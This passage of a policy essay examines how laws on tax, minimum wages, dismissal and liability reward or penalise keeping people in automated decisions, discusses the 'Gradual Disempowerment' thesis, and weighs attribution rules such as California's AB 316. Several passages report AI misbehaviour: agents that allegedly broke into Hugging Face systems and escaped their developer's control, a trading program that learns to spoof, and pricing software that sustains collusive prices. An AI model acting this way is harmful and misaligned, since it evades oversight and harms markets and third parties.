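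A cheaper machine can replace a worker, but it also lowers the cost of the product, so the firm may sell more and need more staff. Curtis and colleagues estimate that this growth explains 90% of the increase in production workers. Production jobs grew slightly more than the plants' expansion would predict, which suggests that the machines made production workers more useful. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, cheaper capital shifts tasks from people to machines, which would imply the opposite.

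The two findings are compatible. Tuzel and Zhang studied small firms in many industries and sorted jobs by how routine they were, while Curtis and colleagues studied factories and counted all production workers together. A factory can hire more production workers overall while cutting the most repetitive jobs. Neither study found that tax relief reduced total employment.

The 9.5% may overstate the national gain, because plants that benefited may have taken sales from plants that didn't. A county-level study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite partly addresses this. Employment rose by 2% in counties highly exposed to the write-off relative to less exposed counties, so the new jobs did not merely move between neighbouring plants.

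Tuzel and Zhang's results could even mean that human direction increased, since managers and engineers usually have more say over a firm's machines than tellers do. But a teller who can stop a suspicious withdrawal also controls a decision, and job counts don't show whether anyone took over that power when she left.

### Higher minimum wages

A higher minimum wage raises the cost of human labor but not of machines. Lordan and Neumark (2018, *People versus machines*) used survey data from 1980 to 2015 to examine its effect on Americans with no more than a high-school education. They classed the third of jobs with the most routine tasks as automatable, and measured the share of low-skilled workers in each industry and area who held such jobs.

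A 10% higher minimum wage reduced the share of low-skilled workers in automatable jobs by about 1% overall and 1.8% in manufacturing. That share was about 30%, so a typical change would be from 30% to 29.7%. The effects were larger for some groups, including older workers in manufacturing. The study also found some evidence of better opportunities for higher-skilled workers. However, it inferred automation from the kinds of jobs that disappeared, so a factory that moved its routine work abroad would look the same in the data as one that bought a robot.

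In *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson and four colleagues linked customs records to confidential census data and counted a manufacturer as adopting robots when it first imported one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the data covered about 240,000 firms between 1992 and 2021. A 10% higher minimum wage raised the likelihood of adoption by about 8% of its average level. The figure was 8.4% when the researchers compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where local economies were similar but minimum wages differed.

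The 8% increase is a clear response to a rule, but it explains only a small part of automation. If 50 firms in 1,000 would have bought robots anyway, it adds four more. The study did not measure what happened to the workers. Lichtenberg also cites studies from Turkey, China and Germany that link higher minimum wages to more robots, so the pattern is not unique to American law.

Research published by the Cato Institute also linked higher minimum wages to more patent applications for automation, but not for other inventions. A general boom in innovation would probably have raised both. Automation patents had not begun to rise before the wage increases.

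### Rules on dismissal

Dismissal costs can protect existing jobs from automation but also discourage firms from creating new ones. *Robots and labor regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2023) compared 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found that industries used fewer robots where the law protected workers more strongly from dismissal. On this evidence, such laws mainly protect existing jobs.

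Looser rules on temporary contracts seem to have the opposite effect. *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) examines manufacturing in 18 European countries, five of which had made it much easier to employ people on fixed-term contracts. After these reforms, more firms introduced new products. The share of innovative firms that changed only their production processes fell by 10 percentage points, about a third of its earlier level. Process changes often aim to cut labour costs, though they also include new software that replaces nobody. Firms that could hire people temporarily apparently had less reason to look for ways to do without them.

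Canton (2026), in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen*, studied a sample of 12,096 firms from a 2025 survey in Europe and elsewhere. Firms were less likely to use AI where the rules on collective dismissal were stricter. Each additional unit on the OECD's strictness scale was associated with a probability of using AI that was 9.5 percentage points lower. The gap between countries was widest among large firms. Canton attributes this to the cost of reorganising a large workforce, which in the Netherlands is about 2.6 years' salary for each worker affected.

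Firms can adopt cloud computing without reorganising their staff, and its adoption showed almost no link with dismissal law. This supports Canton's explanation. But digital security tools showed a link of 9.9 points, as strong as the one for AI. Installing security software rarely makes anyone redundant, so something else about these countries may explain part of both results.

*Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026), the European Commission paper behind Canton's article, adds an economic model in which some firms that adopt new technology hire more people and others cut staff. A dismissal rule that delays AI adoption therefore may not save jobs. These studies also don't show whether anyone checks the AI's decisions. They would count a bank as an adopter whether its staff use AI to draft letters or it lets AI refuse loans without human review.

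### Products built around a legal line

Some companies and hospitals have designed products specifically to qualify for lighter legal requirements that depend on human involvement. In the best-documented cases, they did this by keeping or adding a person.

Duke University's hospitals use a system called Sepsis Watch to find patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the developers worked with regulators to make sure it counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device, which would have needed approval. A nurse monitors the system's list of at-risk patients and calls the treating doctor, who decides what to do.

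Madeleine Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the sepsis system in 2020, found that its success depended on nurses learning how and when to raise an alert so that busy doctors would listen. But the law may not be why the system kept people involved, because few hospitals in 2018 would have let software treat sepsis alone. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance also classed software that alerts staff to sepsis as a medical device, so a doctor's involvement would probably no longer exempt a similar new product.

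American call centres responded to a legal rule by giving people much less useful work. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system" unless the person called has consented. Damages are $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. For years, regulators and many courts decided whether a system fell under the ban by asking whether it could dial without human intervention. The software company LiveVox therefore sold a product called Human Call Initiator. The software chose a number, a "clicker agent" clicked to launch the call, and a different employee spoke to whoever answered.

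If a click takes five seconds and the clicker earns $15 an hour, she launches 720 calls an hour at a cost of about two cents each. If one automatic call in 1,000 would lead to a $500 claim, each click saves the firm an expected 50 cents, so *T* is −50 cents per call. In *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery* (2016), the clicker could see how many colleagues were free and pause the calls, but she didn't choose whom to call. A federal judge in Florida nevertheless accepted that her click meant the law didn't cover the system, and several other courts agreed.

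The Supreme Court removed most of this reward in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), which limited the definition of an autodialer to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A debt collector that calls its own customers from a list now rarely needs a human clicker under federal law. Florida's 2021 telemarketing law created a new reward by covering automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. A 2023 amendment changed "or" to "and", so a firm can now argue that its calls fall outside the law if a person does either task.

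New York City's law on hiring algorithms gives employers a similar choice. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an annual audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can avoid the law's requirements by having a recruiter give the score no more weight than an interview.

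For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted the notice. The researchers could not tell whether the others had broken the law, used no such tool or decided that their recruiters' involvement exempted them. A common warning sign of discrimination is one group's selection rate falling below 80% of another's, and nearly all the published audits showed results above that level. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

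Weak enforcement made it easy for employers to do nothing. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had found one problem in a check of 32 companies, where the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations. The law is therefore poor evidence that employers reorganised their hiring, although it shows how much they could gain by describing a process as human.

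Public bodies sometimes respond to legal challenges by giving up an algorithm. In 2017 a federal court let Houston teachers pursue a claim that the school district violated their due process rights by judging them with secret scoring software. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers couldn't verify. Crootof and colleagues point out that involving a person in a decision makes such challenges harder to win, so another district might keep its software and have an administrator sign each decision.

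These examples show that firms do not always respond by removing people, but they are not a representative sample. A company that adds a person to satisfy a rule has to tell a regulator or court, while one that decides not to create a reviewer's job because of a tax or liability rule leaves nothing to investigate. Even if someone noticed such a decision, it would be hard to attribute to a rule. Aurora, for example, would have built driverless trucks whatever the limits on driving hours.

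### Whether cost and capability explain more

The main competing explanation is that firms automate when software is good, fast and cheap enough, and that legal rules hardly matter. Much of the evidence supports this. An online shop that pays $0.99 for an AI answer instead of $6 for an employee's has reason to automate even without a tax advantage.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied AI use across 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Low adoption was most closely linked to practical obstacles: lack of data or expertise, incompatible systems, or a belief that AI wasn't useful to the firm. This link grew stronger over time, while the link with costs and with legal and privacy concerns weakened. Firms that use AI heavily may notice skill shortages more, so the survey can't fully separate cause from effect.

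The same study also found that AI use was lower where strict hiring and firing rules applied to industries with high staff turnover, and where regulation limited competition among important suppliers, such as energy and telecommunications companies. Such rules raise the cost of using AI whether or not a person supervises it.

The age of the workers affected is further evidence that AI's capability, rather than tax, explains the fall in employment. Lichtenberg describes an earlier study by Brynjolfsson's team, which used payroll records for millions of Americans. After generative AI spread in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Payroll tax applies equally to programmers aged 24 and 45, so it can't explain the difference. Software developers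 also became more expensive from 2022, when a tax change forced firms to spread the deduction for many of their salaries over several years, but that can't explain the difference either.

The robot study suggests how large the effect of a rule might be. An 8% rise in adoption for a 10% rise in the minimum wage is a ratio of 0.8. If firms responded to the employer's payroll tax of 7.65% in the same way, it would increase adoption by about

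0.8 × 7.65% ≈ 6%.

This is a rough guide. A minimum wage affects only low-paid workers, and employers can pass some payroll tax on to staff through lower wages. Firms may also respond more strongly with AI because it is easier to adopt than a robot. But the estimate suggests that rules change the decisions of firms that were already close to automating, and that cost and capability determine how many firms are close.

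To tell whether firms remove humans because of rules or only because of the technology's cost and capability, researchers need to compare firms that have access to the same technology at the same price but face different rules. Behaviour should differ on either side of a border or size limit, or before and after a legal change, only if the rules matter. Several rules that directly affect human involvement would allow such a comparison.

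| Rule | Comparison | Expected difference if the rule matters |
|---|---|---|
| US registration of online investment advisers | Small advisers before and after March 2025, compared with advisers managing over $100 million | Small advisers give less personal advice |
| Insurers' fees for eye scans | Clinics whose insurers pay much more for software's diagnosis, and clinics whose insurers pay only slightly more | More scans without a doctor where the gap is larger |
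| State laws requiring a doctor to confirm insurers' refusals | Small claims in states with and without such laws | Fewer refusals where a doctor must review them |
| Britain's looser rules on automated decisions | British and EU lenders before and after the change | More decisions without a reviewer in Britain |

Each comparison has weaknesses. Firms can deliberately stay just below a size limit, and states that pass a law may differ in other ways from those that don't. Researchers would also need to know how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they correct the software. Without those figures, a British lender that dismissed 100 reviewers who never changed a decision would appear to have given up much human direction.

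### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that separate pressures add up. It argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot run without people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can strike, resign or refuse an order.

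If AI does this work better and more cheaply, organisations have a reason to use it, and those that refuse may lose to competitors. The paper also claims that the losses reinforce each other. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for favourable rules. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages depends less on its citizens' cooperation. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes them harder to bring back.

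If this is right, rules with a positive *T* are partly a result of automation as well as a cause of it. Suppose that automating 100 posts leads to political and economic changes that automate another 100 × *r*, which in turn lead to more. The total is

100 ÷ (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 0.3, the 100 posts become about 143, which is a serious increase but a limited one. If *r* is 1 or more, the process doesn't stop by itself. If automation provokes laws that protect people, *r* is negative, and at −0.3 the total is only about 77. The paper's argument is qualitative and gives no such figure, but its most alarming conclusion needs a high value of *r*.

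The economic part of the argument has some support. The minimum-wage studies show that firms respond when people become more expensive than machines. Acemoglu and colleagues report that workers' share of income in American private business outside farming fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017, while industrial robots spread. But most of that fall came before modern AI, and economists also attribute it to foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4% without reducing employment. They caution that the longer-term effects are uncertain.

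The evidence that institutions are changing their rules to encourage automation is more mixed. Britain has made automated decisions easier, the EU may follow, and the United States has made its tax write-off for equipment permanent. Over the same period, American states have passed laws requiring a human to review insurers' refusals, and California has tightened its rules on driverless cars. Doctors, drivers and voters evidently still have enough influence to win protection, so *r* may currently be negative in some fields.

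Defenders of the paper can reply that they would expect this while institutions still need people, and that resistance will weaken once governments and companies depend on people less. That reply is coherent, but it means that today's laws can't refute the theory, and it weakens the claim that the process is already under way.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of the political step, because their governments can also raise money without relying much on taxes on work. Many of these governments have been unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. If AI revenue has similar effects, the outcome may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives. The comparison still understates the risk from AI, because Norway's government continued to need Norwegians as teachers, soldiers and civil servants,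 and capable AI could reduce a government's need for all of them.

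## Ways to remove the reward for leaving people out

If doctors, drivers and voters still have the influence to change these rules, they have to decide what to aim for. Lawmakers could bring *T*, the autonomy advantage, down to zero, push it below zero to favour people, or leave it positive wherever machines do better work. Each aim has serious defenders.

### Equal treatment, automation rights or human direction

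Ryan Abbott, who compared the liability of drivers and driverless cars, wants the law to treat human and AI conduct more neutrally. He told BRINK that the law often discriminates between the two without anyone intending it. He thinks firms should choose between a person and a machine based on cost and performance, and that a burden on only one of them distorts the choice. Neutrality also means lawmakers don't have to know which of the two is better. Abbott doesn't claim that machines have rights.

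This approach also removes rules that protect people. Abbott would let a machine's owner hold the copyright in whatever the machine writes. The studio in the earlier example would then no longer lose $30,000 by leaving out its illustrator, and might dismiss her.

Equal treatment is also hard to define. Applying identically worded rules to people and machines can be absurd. For example, a driverless truck doesn't get tired, so requiring it to park for a ten-hour rest would serve no purpose. Holding both to the same standard of performance can still leave *T* above zero. If people had to meet the machine's standard, as Abbott suggests for work that machines do better, a surgeon who injured twice as many patients as a surgical robot would cost her hospital twice the damages. *T* would then be positive only because she did more harm. Only the part of *T* that differences in harm don't explain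 is worth removing.

*Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) goes further than neutrality, proposing a right to demand AI, a duty to deploy it where it outperforms people, and sometimes a ban on human intervention. Lobel's best argument is that legislators insist on a person most firmly where the stakes are highest, which is also where avoidable mistakes do the most damage. She wants legislators to compare the machine with the people who now do the work on performance, access, opacity, ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. As a precedent, she cites aviation rules that let aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

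Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She cites a federal finding that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but the underlying study recorded only the last failure before each crash and warned against treating it as the cause. The aviation rule takes one control out of the pilots' hands but keeps both pilots in the cockpit. A duty to automate is also hard to undo. Froomkin and colleagues feared that if every hospital had to let software make a diagnosis, doctors could lose the skill to notice its errors.

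Others value human direction even where it adds no accuracy. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that the law has given legal personality to nonhuman things for two thousand years, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom it can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent can act without such an officeholder, and a court cannot cross-examine or imprison software. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a second reason: people whom an institution needs can refuse an order.

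Keeping people in these workflows costs society wages and sometimes causes mistakes. But Rajagopalan's argument requires fewer people than it may seem to. Two guardians act for the Whanganui River in New Zealand without approving everything the river does. By the same reasoning, a bank needs a named person with the power to change or stop its lending system, but may not need a clerk to approve every loan.

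Neutrality is the best default for ordinary commercial rules because it requires the least evidence. Lobel's duty to automate requires proof that the machine does better in unusual cases as well as on average. The case for human direction for its own sake is strongest where someone may need to refuse or answer for a decision, as with the use of force. But all three goals count against a rule that penalises an investment adviser for telephoning a client, unless someone can show that the call does harm.

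### Attribution rules

An *attribution rule* determines who is legally treated as having done or known something when an AI system acts. One such rule, California's AB 316, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

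An analysis of the bill, California Legislature's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without properly testing it around construction zones. A car misreads a road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. The company might once have argued that the software's decision was an independent cause that broke the link between the poor testing and the injury, but it no longer can. The pedestrian still has to prove that the testing was careless and contributed to the crash.

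Few defendants had tried blaming the AI itself, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found none who had succeeded. Its main example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The bill's supporters wanted to settle the question without waiting for years of litigation. University of San Diego (2025), home of one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that AI has no liability insurance or bank account, so a victim who could blame only the software would have no recourse.

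AB 316 therefore lowers *T* only a little. If a court would have accepted the defence in one of every 50 cases that the victim would otherwise have won, abolishing it adds $10,000 to the expected cost of a $500,000 injury. AB 316 would probably add nothing in the earlier example of the hospital that replaced its radiologist with software, because the hospital could still use its defence that it had carefully chosen a well-tested product.

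The technology trade group TechNet objected that the bill risked creating strict liability. The final text largely answers this by letting defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. But a developer could use the same provisions to escape liability, by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the unusual way its agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that this reasoning misallocates responsibility. American courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The developer's argument should therefore often fail, but only after expensive expert evidence.

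AB 316's exception for other people's fault matters more for the token human. A developer can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm on its own, but it can still blame the nurse who approved the message. Developers therefore have the same reason as before to want a person with little power between their software and the victim.

Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat a system's acts like an employee's would change more. If a court asked whether the software's reading fell below that of a competent radiologist, the patient in the example would have the same 60% chance of winning against either hospital. Each hospital would face an expected cost of $300,000, and the $250,000 advantage per injury would disappear. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) extends attribution to intent. It proposes that courts weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional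 for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. That test could cover the trading program that teaches itself to spoof, but with many factors to weigh, firms would be unsure of the outcome until a judge ruled.

### AB 316 and similar rules in 2026

No court appears to have applied AB 316 yet. It could come up in San Francisco, where a judge coordinated twelve injury cases against OpenAI in February. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. If AB 316 covers harm that occurred before 2026, OpenAI could not argue in its defense that ChatGPT acted on its own, though it could still dispute whether the product was defective or caused the harm.

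California's own lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, shows that the argument may instead shift to whether the harm was foreseeable. It concerns a July cyberattack in which hundreds of the company's experimental agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AB 316 removes a defence but creates no new right to sue, so the state relied on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. AB 316 still lets defendants argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and the complaint answers that argument in advance. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing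 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Courts elsewhere have reached similar results without a special statute. In June a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own business expression and rejected the defence that users can check the answers. Rejecting that defence stops a company from using its customers as the human reviewers of its AI's output.

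Under a narrower rule that Utah has had since 2024, a business accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. Congress may go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called in September for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses it.

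### Standards that don't depend on intention

Attribution doesn't help a claimant who must prove a state of mind that nobody had. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that courts already know how to decide cases without proof of a state of mind. In contract cases, they ask what a reasonable person would have understood a party to mean, whatever the party actually thought. In negligence cases, they hold even a well-meaning driver to a standard of reasonable care.

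"The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions", by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, argues that nobody should get a lighter duty by substituting an AI agent for a human one. It proposes two ways for courts to apply this principle. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or, where a person would be liable only if they acted intentionally or recklessly, the court could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

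If the trading firm's program learned to place and cancel large orders, a regulator would ask whether a reasonable firm would have noticed the pattern and stopped it. The regulator would no longer have to find a programmer who asked for decoys. Removing the supervisor who might have noticed the pattern would count against the firm, because a reasonable firm would have kept some way of noticing it.

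Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law is more lenient with people. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood his words could frighten someone, because a stricter rule would scare people away from lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be scared into silence, but the companies that build and use programs can be. A developer liable for careless falsehoods may block accurate statements about politicians as well as false ones.

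The proposal could also make *T* negative. An American politician who sues a human journalist for defamation must prove that the journalist knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin would require a politician suing the maker of a language model to prove only carelessness in its design or training. They would mostly apply the ordinary law, however, when a person writes the prompt and publishes the result. A publisher might therefore regain some protection by having an editor enter the prompt and publish the output, so the proposal would reward adding a token human. Objective standards also fit civil penalties better than criminal ones, because imprisoning someone who intended nothing is much harder to justify than fining the firm.

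### Duties that follow the activity

Early debates about AI law focused on what should happen when an AI system replaces a human driver, doctor or judge, which Kaminski calls the "substitution effect" in *The Developing Law of AI*. Lawmakers can avoid some of that problem by attaching a duty to the activity. In most of the United States, for example, a company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage however careful it was, whether an employee or a timer set off the charge.

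Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents. Suppose careful management cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 1%. Under a negligence rule, the careful firm pays nothing for the remaining 1%, and victims bear an expected loss of $100,000 a year. For this reason, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980, negligence gives people a reason to take care but too little reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Under strict liability, the firm pays the $100,000, so it may run fewer agents or keep a person who can stop them. Strict liability therefore raises *V*, the value of that person's work in the deployer's calculation.

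Strict liability is neutral between AI and human workers only if it also covers firms whose employees do the same work. Few legislators would replace negligence with strict liability for everyone who drives a van or gives advice. Strict liability suits a small number of activities that can cause very large losses.

For everyday duties, a gentler method is to build agents that obey existing law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse to do what would be illegal for a person. Such an agent would not trade on the secret merger tip in the experiment described earlier. This design would offer no protection where the same conduct is lawful for a person.

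To write activity-based rules, someone also has to work out what each old rule was for. Limits on driving hours exist because people get tired. The closest equivalent for a driverless truck is a schedule for cleaning and testing its sensors, and a regulator has to learn how often that is necessary. Kaminski warns that risk regulation "comes with baggage". For example, a rule about overall risk may give an injured person no grounds to sue.

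### Exemptions and prices without a cliff

Some advantages disappear as soon as a person helps. When the advantage is financial, lawmakers can reduce it gradually instead. If a $10,000 fee reduction shrinks in proportion to the share of cases in which staff take part, a firm that involves them in 5% of cases loses $500 instead of the full amount. A legal status such as federal registration is all or nothing, so it needs a threshold well away from the cases where a person is most useful.

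Prices are easier to correct in principle, because the buyer can pay the same for the same result. Medicare could pay one fee for a retinal diagnosis, whether software or a doctor makes it. Choosing that fee is difficult. Raising the doctor's fee from $30.39 to the software's $46.76 would cost about $1.6 million for every 100,000 readings by a doctor. If the software's fee were lowered to $30.39, a clinic that pays $25 per patient for its software would have $5.39 left, and some clinics might stop offering the test to patients who never visit a specialist.

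Even if Medicare pays the same fee with or without a doctor, a clinic still earns nothing extra for having a doctor check the software's work. Paying for every check would encourage clinics to do cursory ones. Medicare could instead pay for independent checks of a random sample, so that a clinic could not earn more by having its own doctor sign off faster. Payroll taxes need a different fix because they raise the cost of employing a person, whatever the price of the result.

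### Tests of what the reviewer can do

Rules that reward human involvement need a test that token involvement would fail. California's new law on automated dismissals shows how much the wording matters. Hale (2026) reported in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* that AI can no longer discipline or fire workers by itself. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, no other state has such a ban. An employer that relies *primarily* on an automated system must also notify the worker, describe the data on request and have a person "corroborate" the system's output.

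An employer can avoid the duty to corroborate by saying that the system was only one of several factors. To disprove that, a worker would need to know how the manager reached her decision. Corroboration is also weaker than independent judgement if the manager looks only for evidence that supports the system's output.

A better test would require evidence, which an outsider can check, that the reviewer has authority, time and competence. The firm's records should show that she has changed results without being penalized. A regulator can compare her review time with her caseload. Planted errors can measure her competence, but an outside auditor should choose them because the firm would be tempted to plant obvious ones. If she catches 30 of 50, her true detection rate is probably between 46% and 74%, so the result would not establish whether she meets a 50% pass mark. A small firm may not handle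 enough decisions to narrow that range.

A stricter test doesn't necessarily produce better review. In the earlier example, a lender could use a token reviewer to avoid legal duties that would cost €60,000, while a careful team would have cost the lender €100,000 more than it saved by catching mistakes. If the token reviewer no longer qualifies, the lender's cheapest choice is to let software decide alone and pay the €60,000. Applicants would at least regain the explanations and the right to challenge decisions that they lost when the lender used a token reviewer.

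Crootof, Kaminski and Price recommend regulating the human-machine system as a whole. They warn against dividing work according to what people and machines each do well, because combining them creates new weaknesses, such as a slow handover or misplaced trust. A lawmaker should first decide why the person is there. Someone who corrects errors needs time, training and a screen that shows the system's reasoning, while someone who is there to give an applicant a hearing needs to meet the applicant and may need little technical skill. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point to nuclear plants, where regulators examine control rooms, staffing and training along with the reactor. Such supervision is expensive, so it suits hospitals and power grids better than online shops.

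### Checking bills before they pass

A legislature could estimate *T* before it votes. Its staff would list what a firm must pay or do when a person takes part and when nobody does, then subtract. Staff already make rough estimates of this kind, and for AB 316 they estimated that an eight-hour court day costs about $10,500. The table applies this comparison to four rules.

| Rule | What changes when a person takes part | Effect on *T* |
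|---|---|---|
| SEC's 2024 rule for online advisers | One personal conversation can end federal registration | Positive |
| Five-year exemption for trucks' warning beacons | Nothing, because the truck's equipment decides | None for a person aboard |
| California's law on automated dismissals | Employer may discipline or dismiss, with lighter duties if the system matters less | Negative |
| AB 316 | Nothing, though the defendant may still blame that person | Slightly lower than before |

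Lawmakers can't judge whether the result is good from *T* alone, because a strongly negative value might mean that money is being spent on token humans. Lobel's comparison of people and machines would help. Her shorter essay, *The Case for Automation Rights*, adds the protection of rights and liberties to the criteria, which makes the comparison more useful for decisions about loans or dismissals.

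Checking bills one at a time would still miss combined effects. If a human reviewer's margin is $10,000, three rules that each add $4,000 to *T* would look harmless separately, but together they would add $12,000 and remove her. The check would also miss old rules that became a problem only once machines could do the work. Legislatures would therefore need to check existing law every few years, starting with occupations where AI has recently improved.

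### The truck observer

The rule that limits a safety driver's hours but not an observer's doesn't depend on blame or intention, so neither AB 316 nor an objective standard would change it. AB 316 matters only after a crash in California, when it would prevent the company from blaming the truck.

Extending the limits to observers would make the rule look neutral but give companies another reason to remove everyone from the cab. Requiring a person aboard would prevent them from doing so. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required this in 2023, also numbered AB 316, and a nearly identical one in 2024. Lobel supports the first veto, arguing that a person who overrides the truck may make it less safe.

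A rule based on risk could let the person stay aboard but limit what she may do. She could take the wheel during her first 11 hours of driving time. After that, she could only press a button that makes the truck pull over by itself, which a tired person can do without steering a loaded truck. The exception should apply only on routes where the company already runs the same truck with no one aboard. Otherwise, a company could keep an exhausted safety driver working in an unproven truck by calling her a passenger.

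Suppose she earns $450 for the 15-hour run to Phoenix. In the first months of driverless service, while rare faults are still coming to light, she might prevent $500 in expected losses per trip. The $50 difference is less than the $120 it costs to arrange a relay of drivers, so the company would leave her out under today's rule but keep her under the new one. Once the truck improves and she prevents only $100 in losses, the company will leave the seat empty under any neutral rule.

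### The internet adviser

The SEC could let small online investment advisers keep their exemption even if their staff talk to anyone. It could still exclude firms without a working website by requiring that at least 80% of a firm's clients get their regular advice from the software. The firm in the earlier example would keep its $10,000 saving and could hire the planner whose conversations bring in $8,000 more than she costs.

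A conventional adviser might evade this test by signing up hundreds of people with tiny accounts on its website while its planners serve a few rich clients. Also requiring the software to manage a minimum share of the firm's client money would make that harder. Replacing the website exemption with one that ignores how a firm gives advice would be more neutral, but it would either move many small advisers out of state regulation or return the online firms to it.

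Ayres and Balkin's approach would complement the change by holding a firm whose software does a fiduciary's work to the same high standard of care as a human adviser. The firm could not defend itself by saying that no employee had advised the nervous retiree in the earlier example. An employee who noticed the software's mistake could call him.

However the registration rules changed, many clients would still never speak to anyone, because a conversation could cost the adviser more than it earns from their accounts. An adviser that charges 0.25% earns $50 a year from a $20,000 account, and an hour with a planner might cost it $60.

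### The independent pricing program

Attribution is least effective against a program that keeps prices high by tracking its rivals. A supporter of AB 316 listed price collusion among the harms AI can cause, but acknowledged that the bill doesn't lighten the plaintiff's burden of proof. The plaintiff must still prove an agreement, and there isn't one, even if the law treats the program as an employee or presumes that it intended the high price.

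Only a new prohibition would make this conduct illegal. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that have certain collusive properties, and testing the software to find them. A regulator could force a price cut in a simulated market, as Calvano and colleagues did, and see whether the program punishes it. The regulator could repeat the same test many times, which it couldn't do with a human manager.

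Such a test would produce mistakes in both directions. An ordinary program that matches a rival's discount may seem to be punishing the rival. A firm could also pass the test and then let its program keep learning from the live market, so the regulator would have to repeat the test.

A ban that covered only software would make *T* negative. A petrol chain could have a manager click to approve each price and claim that a person had set it, as call centres once did with telephone numbers. Covering people as well would close that gap, but a village petrol station owner who matches the price across the road might then break the law. The most workable compromise is probably to cover any price that software recommends, even if a person approves it, and to exempt owners who check a competitor's price and set their own without software.

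Even a perfectly neutral rule would not bring people back to setting individual prices. A shop that reprices 50,000 products every hour makes 1.2 million decisions a day. Checking each one for ten seconds would take more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. One manager could still choose the pricing program's goal, cap its prices and look into any price that stays high after costs fall.
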